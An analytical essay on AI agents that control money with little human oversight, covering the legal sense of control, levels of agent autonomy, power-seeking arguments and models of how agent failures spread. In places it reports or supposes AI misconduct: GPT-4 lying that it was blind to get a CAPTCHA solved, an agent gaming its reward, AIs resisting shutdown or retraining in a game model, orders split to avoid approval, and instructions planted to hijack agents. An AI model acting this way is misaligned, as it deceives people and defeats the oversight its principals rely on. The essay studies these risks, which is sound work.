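# AI systems that control resources with little human oversight: how the risks arise, spread and compound

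## What it means for an AI system to control resources with little supervision

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, to pursue a goal someone has given it. Developers began connecting early agents to cryptocurrency wallets in 2023, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes, and the tools for doing so are now easy to get. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a toolkit that lets an agent manage a wallet, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists other products that require no engineering work. Other agents spend through ordinary company accounts. In both cases, software decides where money goes, often before anyone has looked at the decision.

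### A purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker sets up an agent to buy its timber, screws and packaging. The firm gives the agent a login to a company account and a budget of $50,000 a month, and tells it to keep the workshop stocked at the lowest cost. The agent reads the stock records, asks suppliers for prices, places orders and pays. The firm is the agent's principal, which means the person or organisation an agent acts for.

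The furniture maker rents access to the AI inside its agent. This AI is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many different agents. The model reads text and proposes the next step. The software around it stores the login, keeps a memory of past orders, calls the bank's payment service and enforces whatever limits the firm has set. An agent's capability and safety depend largely on this surrounding software, the "envelope", according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. Two firms can therefore run the same model at very different risk if one firm's envelope blocks payments to unknown suppliers and the other's passes on whatever the model proposes. Two agents that seem unrelated, such as one buying timber and one trading shares, may also make the same mistake because they contain the same model.

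Automated spending predates AI agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) begins its account with algorithmic trading inside regulated firms and with smart contracts, which are programs that move cryptocurrency when certain conditions hold. Those systems follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as a system that holds money or payment credentials over time, plans and carries out transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems, including other agents. This definition excludes trading bots with fixed rules and chatbots that give financial advice but cannot pay anyone. It includes the purchasing agent once the firm stops confirming each order.

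### Owning money and controlling it

The $50,000 belongs to the furniture maker. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person, natural persons (human beings) and juridical ones (companies and similar bodies), and an AI system is neither. A state could create a third kind, but a legal person has to be able to make contracts, own property and face meaningful sanctions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that sanctions are difficult to apply to a model because it is a mathematical object that may run on a different server at every call, and after its developer retrains it, nobody can say for certain whether it is the same defendant. In the United States, an AI system can manage assets but cannot own them, and the law attributes everything it does to some person or company, according to Hoppe's *Are Contracts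 Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found it "not clear presently" that any AI system was advanced enough for legal personality, as Legal Futures reported in *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

Resource control is the practical power to spend or use money, accounts or computing power, regardless of who legally owns them. An AI system with this power can cause a loss that the owner bears. Lawyers who work on cryptocurrency have needed a similar concept for some time. JD Supra's summary, *Law Commission's final report on digital assets*, describes control as the factual ability to use an asset and to give others access to it or exclude them.

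How much control a login gives depends on the asset it unlocks. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the March 2026 work of the taskforce, a panel of lawyers and technical experts. On the panel's analysis, knowing the password to a bank account is not genuine control, because the balance is a debt that the bank owes to its customer, and the debt survives even if someone deletes the ledger entry. A private key is a secret number that authorises transfers on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Whoever holds the key does have that control, because they can move the asset without waiting for a court, much as a person holding a banknote can walk off with it.

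If the agent spends through a bank account, a manager at the furniture maker who sees something odd can ask the bank to freeze the account. If the firm moves the budget into a blockchain wallet and only the agent's software has the key, the firm still owns the money, but nobody there can spend it or get it back except through the agent. Switching the agent off would make the money inaccessible unless someone had kept a copy of the key. Firms can choose arrangements in between. DLA Piper's list includes wallets that need several keyholders to sign, smart contracts that limit when and how assets move, and custodians who hold the key for the owner.

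A company can also separate ownership from control, without cryptography. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that an ownerless AI system cannot found a corporation under existing rules, because legal persons have to oversee the management. But people can set up a company and leave the decisions to an agent. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage. An agent named Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, and hires the employees, Quinn reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). The same article describes a draft law in Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, that would let AI agents serve as the recognised managers of a new type of company. Such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, as part of a test supervised by the state,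 as Stan explained in *Delaware AIC* (2026). No legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November 2026. If it became law, the company would own the assets and the agent would control them, with the state's approval.

### How closely people check

Approval before each action is the tightest form of supervision. The purchasing agent drafts an order, and a manager must approve it before any money is spent. *SoK* classes such tools as co-pilot systems and excludes them from its definition of an autonomous agent. If the agent prepares 300 orders a day and the manager spends a minute on each, approvals take five hours a day, and the firm may gain little from using the agent.

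Under live monitoring, the agent pays without waiting for approval, while someone watches the orders and can halt them. This protects the firm only if that person spots a fault before the damage is complete. Review afterwards is looser still. A bookkeeper might go through the ledger on Friday, find that one supplier has been overcharging, correct the agent's instruction and dispute the card payments. But the bookkeeper cannot take back an irreversible action, such as a final blockchain transfer or the deletion of records that had no backup. In the loosest arrangement, nobody checks at all, either by design or because the person who used to check has changed jobs.

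Oversight is thin when people check few of an agent's actions, or check them only afterwards. The term describes what people do, which may differ from the official procedure. If a manager clicks "approve" 300 times without reading, oversight is thin even though the procedure is strict.

Published scales are coarser than this. *SoK* counts an agent as autonomous if it doesn't need approval for each transaction, whether someone watches it constantly or nobody has checked it for months. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) has three grades: assistive agents that only analyse and recommend, semi-autonomous agents that carry out transactions within bounded permissions, and fully autonomous agents that plan and act independently. Bounded permissions are useful because a spending limit works even when nobody is watching, but they don't replace checks. Suppose the furniture maker requires approval for orders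 above $2,000 and reviews the rest on Fridays. If an agent splits a $10,000 purchase into six orders below that limit, none of them needs approval, whether or not anyone intended to avoid the rule.

### From tool to self-sovereign agent

So far the furniture maker has paid for everything, including the computers its agent runs on. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what changes when an agent pays for itself. A self-sovereign agent earns enough to cover its own running costs and needs no human to keep going. Qu and colleagues give it four properties: it works without real-time oversight, gets and spends its own resources, persists, and adapts. They also describe four levels leading up to full self-sovereignty.

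| Level | What the agent can do | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing power that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor stops the program or withdraws the login |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend funds, and earn at least its running cost | The company that hosts it shuts it down, whatever its balance |
| 3. Persistent | Carry on after losing any one host | Markets or platform rules change and its methods stop paying |
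| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single organisation can readily end it |

The purchasing agent is at Level 1, however large its budget. Level 2 begins at a break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, say a week, and the right-hand side adds up its costs over the same period: running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Their own illustration shows an agent that earns $5 online, from a job such as designing a poster, and pays $0.75 in running costs. If each attempt at a poster costs that much and only some of the posters sell, the agent breaks even by selling three in twenty.

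Real margins look narrower. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer. At that price, an agent working around the clock would spend $168 a week before paying for tools or servers. The condition also concerns an average, so an agent that meets it can still go bankrupt in a bad month. For this reason, the paper has its agents keep reserves.

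At Level 3, persistence means that the agent's survival no longer depends on any one computer or account. The agent continues as a line of copies, which lasts if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. A Level 4 agent can also change its methods when a platform bans automated accounts or a source of income ends. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents whose top-level goal stays as the developer wrote it, for instance "earn revenue", so a Level 4 agent changes only how it pursues that goal.

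Qu and colleagues call self-funding AI agents a near-term possibility, but their evidence is stronger for the components of such an agent than for the whole. In benchmarks, agents cover their costs on a range of tasks, but mostly one isolated task at a time, whereas a self-funding agent has to keep finding work in a changing market. It also has to deal with platforms that demand proof of identity and fraudsters who can trick it into sending them money by planting instructions in the text it reads. The closest existing examples, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, mostly rely on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies.

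Legal problems arise well before Level 4. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then does harm, there is no responsible person to be found. Current doctrine traces harm back to a principal, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it is still unresolved what happens when an agent has outlived its principal or become detached from one. Such a system needs only an income and a hosting company with no reason to investigate, and it doesn't have to copy or modify itself.

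### Automation or autonomy

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), list the idea that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous among the misconceptions of the field. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for example, counts an agent that meets its own costs and hires other agents as "genuinely autonomous". Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of fixed rules, and modern agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. People ascribe it to smart contracts, but an agent on an ordinary server lacks it because an administrator can turn the server off. A wallet adds to neither kind. It lets the agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, which is automation, and a conventional bank's software interface can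 do the same.

Against *The Agent Economy* the objection seems to me decisive.

 

This argument is weaker against Qu and colleagues, whose Level 2 agent also stops running when its host shuts it down. They claim autonomy only for the combination of income, persistence and adaptation, and they argue that control by cloud companies and governments will affect how common such agents become, not whether they can exist. Allen and colleagues do not rule out that such agents can exist. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and say researchers still have to find out which of these threats are realistic.

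The dispute matters less for the furniture maker than it might appear. Its agent has no execution autonomy, and anyone in the office could stop it in a minute, but only if they knew there was a reason to. Automation removes the point at which a person would have checked, so an agent that its owner can switch off at any time may still empty the account over a weekend.

### More resources, fewer checks, more interaction

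Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent waste $400 an hour. If the firm reviews the agent's work every evening, it loses $3,200 over an eight-hour day. If it reviews the work every Friday, it loses $16,000 over the working week. With no review, the loss stops only when it reaches the monthly budget of $50,000. An agent's resources limit the damage a fault can do, and checks determine how close the damage gets to that limit.

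Interaction determines how many others the fault reaches. If a thousand firms run purchasing agents on the same foundation model and an update brings the same fault to all of them, the Friday figure becomes $16 million. This is a common shock, in which one fault hits many agents at once because they share a model, tool or data source. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that such a shared defect defeats the pooling of risk, on which insurance depends. He adds that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could spread their activity over many entities with little capital in each.

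A fault or unsafe plan can also pass from one agent to another, even when the agents run on different models. This is called contagion. For example, the furniture maker's agent reports a false shortage of oak, a supplier's selling agent raises its price in response, and other buyers' agents stock up because the price has risen. Common shocks and contagion are both sources of systemic risk, the risk that many parts of a system fail together. A firm that supervises only its own agent may see nothing wrong except an unusually high price for oak.

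## The arguments for and against giving AI systems resources and fewer checks

### What a check costs and what it catches

The everyday argument for thin oversight is about cost. Most of an agent's decisions are right, so a firm that checks every one may spend more on checking than it saves in mistakes. How many it should check depends on what a mistake costs. Write c for the cost of checking an order, p for the chance that the order is faulty, q for the chance that the manager notices the fault, and L for the loss if nobody does. The check pays for itself when

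p × q × L > c

Suppose one order in a thousand at the furniture maker is faulty, the manager notices six faults in ten, and each check takes a minute of the manager's time, which costs $0.80. If a fault in a small order would cost $400, checking that order saves $0.24 on average, which is less than the check costs. If a fault in a large order would cost $5,000, the check saves $3 on average. Checking breaks even when a fault would cost about $1,330. On these figures, the firm should stop requiring the manager's approval for small orders and keep requiring it for large ones.

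This calculation treats each fault as a separate accident. If someone has changed the agent's instructions so that it overpays on every order, the faults in 300 small orders add up to one large one. A manager who has the same six-in-ten chance of spotting the fault in each order has a 94 per cent chance of noticing it after reading any three. A firm that stops approving small orders therefore still has good reason to sample them.

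Some agents act too fast for people to check even a sample of their actions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on economies of AI agents, proposes that a person verify agents' outputs before they affect the real world. The paper acknowledges that the volume of interactions may make this infeasible, and that a highly capable system might manipulate its reviewers. When people can't keep up, the cost argument still doesn't justify running an agent at full speed without checks, because a firm can slow the agent down, which costs money, or have software do the checking, though software makes errors too.

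### Harm and the control a user cedes

The argument against giving AI agents resources and fewer checks is that they work in chains of steps, so a mistake that nobody catches early carries into later steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, conclude that risks to people rise as users cede more control to an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues grade control in five levels, according to how far the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's course. At the second, the model picks between two branches; at the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems at this level that can go beyond limits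 set in advance, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under headings such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For safety, security and privacy, they judge that risk grows with each level of autonomy. For efficiency and assistance to the user, benefits grow as well. They reasoned from these descriptions and measured no accident rates, so their analysis supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but doesn't show by how much. Their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also hard to reconcile with their own finding that agents can assist people more at every level. They report that supporters of fully autonomous systems hope for help with climate change and hunger and for large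 economic gains. They respond that people should keep some control even over a system that could do all this.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The check worked because those people had an independent source to compare. A manager who sees only an AI agent's own summary of an order has no such source, and may approve a bad order without realizing it.

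The five levels are an imperfect guide to how much money a firm could lose. An agent at the middle level only chooses which payment tool to call, but it can still drain an account, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues raise themselves. An agent that writes and runs its own code is at the top level even if it works on a sealed test machine and can't spend any money. Qu and colleagues cite coding agents that have already produced, with little human guidance, a 100,000-line C compiler, which is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent's budget and the time between checks are a better guide to the possible loss.

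### Two firms and one decision

So far the furniture maker has weighed its own savings against its own losses. Now suppose a rival buys from the same suppliers, also through an agent. Mistaken orders from either firm disrupt prices and deliveries for both. In this invented example, dropping review saves a firm $10,000 a month but adds $4,000 to its own expected monthly loss and $8,000 to its rival's. The table shows how each firm's monthly position changes, in thousands of dollars, compared with both keeping review. The furniture maker's figure comes first.

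| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Furniture maker keeps review** | 0, 0 | −8, +6 |
| **Furniture maker drops review** | +6, −8 | −2, −2 |

The furniture maker does better by 6 if it drops review, whatever its rival does. It gains 6 if the rival keeps review, and loses 2 instead of 8 if the rival drops it. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop review, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Neither manager has misjudged the choice, and more information about the risks would not change what either of them does.

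The trap arises only if a firm that drops review loses less than it saves (here 4 against 10), while the two firms' combined losses exceed that saving (12 against 10). If the harm to the rival were only 5, each firm would gain 1 if both dropped review, and thin oversight would be the sensible outcome for the pair. Supporters and critics of thin oversight therefore disagree partly about how much of the damage from an agent's mistakes falls on outsiders. That depends on how faults spread, for which there are mathematical models.

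Liability makes a firm pay for some of the loss it causes its rival. If a firm expects to pay a share s of that loss, it gains 6 − 8s by dropping review, so it keeps review once s exceeds three quarters. If a court traces the cause in only half the cases and then awards exact damages, the firm still gains 2 by dropping review. Double damages would fix this, but neither award works if the firm can't pay it. If the expected loss of 8 is a 1 per cent chance of losing 800, and the firm at fault has only 300, it expects to pay 3 and still gains 3. Compulsory insurance could close the gap if the insurer charges more to firms that don't review. Tomašev and colleagues include risk-based premiums among their remedies, but they also point to the "problem of many hands", in which many agents contribute to an outcome and it is hard to say whose mistake caused it.

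Repeated dealing can have the same effect without a court. Suppose each firm reviews its agent's work only as long as the other does. A firm that drops review gains 6 in the first month, then loses 2 in every later month because its rival drops review too. If d is the chance that they go on dealing from one month to the next, the expected later losses are 2d/(1 − d), which is more than 6 when d is above 75 per cent. Most neighbouring firms would easily meet that condition. But a rival can't see whether a firm reviews its agent's work. If the rival takes twelve months to find out, and the firm gains 6 in each of them, d has to be above 97.6 per cent, which means the firms must expect to deal with each other for about three and a half years.

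A larger market weakens both remedies. If the same harm of 8 falls on 800 firms instead of one, each loses 0.01, and none has a reason to sue or to watch. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so safer agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, and taxes on actions that harm others. In the two-firm game, any tax above 6 on dropping review would be enough to deter it, if the tax authority could tell which firms had dropped it.

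### Trade between specialised agents

One of the main arguments for giving agents money is that a market of agents with their own budgets will serve people better than one central system. Knowledge of what people need, and of how best to provide it, is scattered, and running the most powerful model on every small task is wasteful. Specialised agents that trade with one another can pass each task to whichever does it well at the lowest price. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for human markets in 1945. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, four agents produce a financial report that none could have produced alone: one coordinates the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trend.

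Prices combine scattered information only if the agents that set them have different information. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that many agents may be copies of a single model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies also share blind spots, so if a thousand of them bid for timber, the price may reflect only one judgment. Prices can also mislead because pricing algorithms can learn to keep them above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating with each other.

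Prices can leave out the harm that one agent does to others. Tomašev and colleagues describe a shared database that one agent fills with near-duplicates of existing entries. Every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate, but the agent responsible pays nothing. They propose a fee for each new entry, high if the entry is 95 per cent redundant and low if it is new and verifiable. They acknowledge that the fee would need tailoring to each problem, since redundancy is sometimes useful, and that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. The argument for specialisation still holds despite these problems, but only for agents that trade under supervision.

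The same paper also claims that a market of agents may be a "more governable substrate" than one very capable system. Nobody can reliably read a large model's intentions from its internals, but an authority could record, slow down or close the channels that carry messages, contracts and payments between agents. Governing agents would then resemble regulating an exchange, which people have done before.

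The paper itself contains much of the case against this claim. A network of agents may acquire abilities that none of its members has, and there may be no clear moment when anyone could notice. The channels are also only as visible as someone has made them, which is why the proposal has agents trade inside a sandbox economy. The purchasing agents of a thousand furniture makers pay through separate accounts, so no authority sees the whole pattern.

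Even a complete record might look harmless until late in a failure. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, describes a fictional failure in July 2028. A bug disables a large internet provider, so companies' agents rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Companies then switch on their own machines, and agents at the power utilities respond to the jump in demand by imposing blackouts. Each agent does what its owner wanted. The story isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is, but a regulator who inspected any one of those agents would have passed it. Tomašev and colleagues have a good argument for designing a market before agents fill it, but that argument gives little reassurance about agents that already trade outside one.

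### Resources and badly aimed goals

The agents in the examples so far either do their jobs or make mistakes, but an agent could also pursue the wrong goal competently. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing power and more time before a shutdown, so an agent that plans well has a reason to acquire all three. If its goal is not what the principal intended, those resources help it reach the wrong goal and make it harder to stop. Stephen Omohundro put forward this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 2012. Its central claim, that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means because they are useful, is known as instrumental convergence.

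Developers can, for mundane reasons, set a goal that doesn't match what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no unwatered tomatoes.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. A state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent can collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end can expect an average score of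 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one and can expect 2/3.

In a simple case, the purchasing agent's future has four possible end points: someone switches it off, or it stays on and settles with one of three suppliers. A reward function can give these end points the scores 1 to 4 in 24 different orders, and shutdown has the top score in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some others, the action that keeps more options open does best under most reward functions. The proof does not assume that machines have a human appetite for power.

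But developers do not pick reward functions by shuffling scores. If the furniture maker succeeds in giving the top score to shutting down on request, its agent is one of the six. The measure of power also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If those functions rewarded only being switched off, shutdown would be the most powerful state.

The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas a real agent follows whatever policy its training produced. Later work narrows this gap. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that someone can redirect by changing a setting. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter on extending the theory to learned policies. But according to *The Veto Variable*, Turner has also argued that trained policies do not generally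 optimise reward, a caution that applies to his own theorem.

Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that AI agents will disempower humanity in pursuit of their goals would have to show that the agents lack values like these. Thorstad thinks current models have them. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

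His logical point is sound, but the GPT-4o exchange is weak support for it. A model that can state the right answer in a conversation may still act differently during a task. In one safety test, GPT-4, an earlier model, needed a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and told the worker that it was blind. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but expects it to predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He expects it to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but a purchasing agent with $50,000 a month has no such chance.

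For agents of that size, it is enough to make the smaller claim that an agent with a budget can do harm by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, without first having to seek money. The developer of a self-funding agent may even make earning money part of its goal. Qu and colleagues expect developers to favour arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer a kind of tax, because these are profitable. A shared wallet at least lets the developer cut off the money, but the developer has no such control over copies that keep all their earnings in their own wallets.

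### Contracts as a reason not to fight

The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, share much of the worry about badly aimed goals but argue that AI systems of roughly human ability should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property, and the developer would have a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differed from the developer's. The system would then have a reason to resist, and each side would do best by striking first.

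Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. As in the review game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to switch AI systems off would not solve this, because humans would have to give something up to keep the promise and could withdraw it later.

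In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Each enforceable contract, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two can make another contract the next day. An attack ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than any attack could bring. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis with the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

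The figure of 1,667 holds only if a trade in ten years' time is worth as much as one today. In Salib and Goldstein's model, discounting the future can make an attack worth more than any number of trades, although they say that it would, in general, only mean that more trades were necessary. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If value falls by 5 per cent a year, all future trade is worth about 21,000 with one trade a day, which makes peace clearly the better choice, but only about 3,000 with one a week, which is too little. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it within months would discount the future far more steeply.

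Even with patient players, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and see granting AI systems rights partly as a signal that humans intend to trade. The game also has no move for ordinary theft, a more familiar problem than war, because any attack in it is total. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that defrauds one supplier and goes on trading with the others.

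One objection is that rights would let an AI system build up wealth and use it to win a later conflict. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model conflict is nearly certain without rights, so rights at worst delay it. They accept that the delay could make things worse if a system used the time to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade with humans. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would be barred from buying weapons or political influence and from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report how they use computing power. They would also have no right to privacy or to copy themselves.

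Given these conditions, Salib and Goldstein are far from supporting thin oversight. They propose combining more resources with closer inspection, and only for systems able to threaten people. They think today's AI systems are too weak for rights to make much difference. Thorstad's doubts also apply here, because if capable AI systems turn out to have scruples of their own, the conflict these rights are meant to prevent becomes less likely.

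### Losing influence without a failure

Peace through trade also requires that people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AI systems become better at every task. Suppose an hour of a system's computing time is worth $500 when spent on research, and the system would need an hour to maintain its servers. A person who takes five hours to do the maintenance and charges $300 in total saves the system $200. Such trade fails if people can do nothing that frees up valuable computing time, or if the energy that keeps them alive is worth more to AI systems than their work.

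*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power as AI replaces them, even if no AI system malfunctions or seeks power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers and human judgement. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more roles, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them. Competition drives each replacement, including the replacement of human overseers. Losses in one area also weaken people in others, for example when economic power buys political influence. People might at first lose only their share of power while still growing richer, and later lose the means to secure what they need.

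In 2021, Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorem, described a concrete version that he called the production web. In his scenario, companies adopt AI management tools and then automate the managers. The most automated firms grow fastest and come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live, and nobody can identify a decision that caused this or a person who can reverse it.

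The same force drives the review game, but there both firms end up 2 worse off, and their accounts would eventually show it. In the production web, profits rise for a long time, so firms never get the usual warning. This also makes the argument hard to test, because we would expect useful automation to bring rising profits and fewer human decisions too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas new technology has often provoked conflict. People form movements, demand laws and refuse to use the technology. They also act on what they expect to happen, as when a bank fails because its customers believe that it will. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise provoke a reaction long before any control is lost.

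Jedlička is right that the slide isn't automatic, and a forecast that leaves out resistance deserves little confidence. But people need ways to resist, and the most effective have been votes, strikes and boycotts. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will weaken all three, so Jedlička's objection is strongest if people react early, while firms and governments still depend on them. Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible than the gradual accounts allow, including some with serious social conflict, and doesn't predict that people will react early.

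## Mathematical models of how failures add up and spread

In the review game, the outcome depended on how much of the damage from one firm's agent fell on the other firm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to derive such effects for large populations of agents, starting from formulas that banks and their supervisors developed for loans. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper, a preliminary version from August 2026, are their own. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so its formulas can show which changes increase or reduce the danger, but not how large it is today.

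### The expected harm from one agent

A bank works out its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee treat an agent in the same way:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × exposure

Severity is the harm that remains after people have caught and repaired what they can. Exposure is what the action can reach, such as the money in an account or the records in a database.

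Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes a harmful error in 0.1 per cent of its tasks, the firm catches and corrects 90 per cent of these errors in time, and each task puts $1,000 at stake. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $0.10 a task. If the firm catches only 50 per cent of the errors and each task puts $100,000 at stake, the expected harm rises to $50 a task. That is 500 times as much, although the agent's error rate is the same. Weaker checking accounts for a factor of 5 and the larger stake for a factor of 100.

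The longer an agent works unchecked, the more likely it is to take a harmful action. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1 per cent, the chance is 1.2 per cent after 12 steps, 39 per cent after 500 and 63 per cent after 1,000. Under this formula, which Nagaraj and Lee use, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles a small risk, because some runs contain more than one harmful action. Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly write that it more than doubles the risk.

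A manager who estimates the three factors separately and then multiplies the averages can badly underestimate the risk, because the factors tend to get worse together. An attacker who plants instructions in a supplier's message may make errors more likely, hide them from reviewers and exploit permissions that the agent rarely needs. Suppose 97 per cent of tasks are like the $0.10 case above and 3 per cent are like the $50 case. The true average is $1.60 a task, but averaging the catch rate and the stake separately before multiplying gives only $0.44.

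Nagaraj and Lee found a similar gap when they simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with attacks in 3 per cent of them. The average loss was $1,775 a session, whereas multiplying the three factors' averages gave $838. Attacks accounted for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions. They built the link between attacks and all three factors into the simulation, so it shows how much such a link matters but not how strong it is in practice.

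### One fault in many agents

An insurer can cover a thousand houses because few of them burn down in the same month. A common shock, such as a bad update to a foundation model that many AI agents share, removes that protection because it reaches all those agents on the same day.

To measure the difference, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 per cent of months. In their model, each agent has an ordinary loss of its own, which averages μ. Now and then, with probability p, a common shock also costs every agent an amount M. If t is the fraction of cases that counts as the worst, and p is no larger than t, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large population is

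M × p / t + μ

If a shock of 100 has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring each month and the ordinary loss is 1, the formula gives an average loss of 100 × 0.005 / 0.01 + 1 = 51 in the worst 1 per cent of months. Each agent loses 101 in the half of those months that contain the shock and about 1 in the other half. The expected loss across all months is only 1.5.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding more agents can't bring the figure below 51. If the same faults struck a thousand agents independently, about five agents would fail in a typical month and about twelve in the worst 1 per cent of months. The average loss per agent in those worst months would be about 2.2. Nagaraj and Lee simulated up to 2,048 agents with other input values and came within 0.4 per cent of the formula. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real agents fail in this way.

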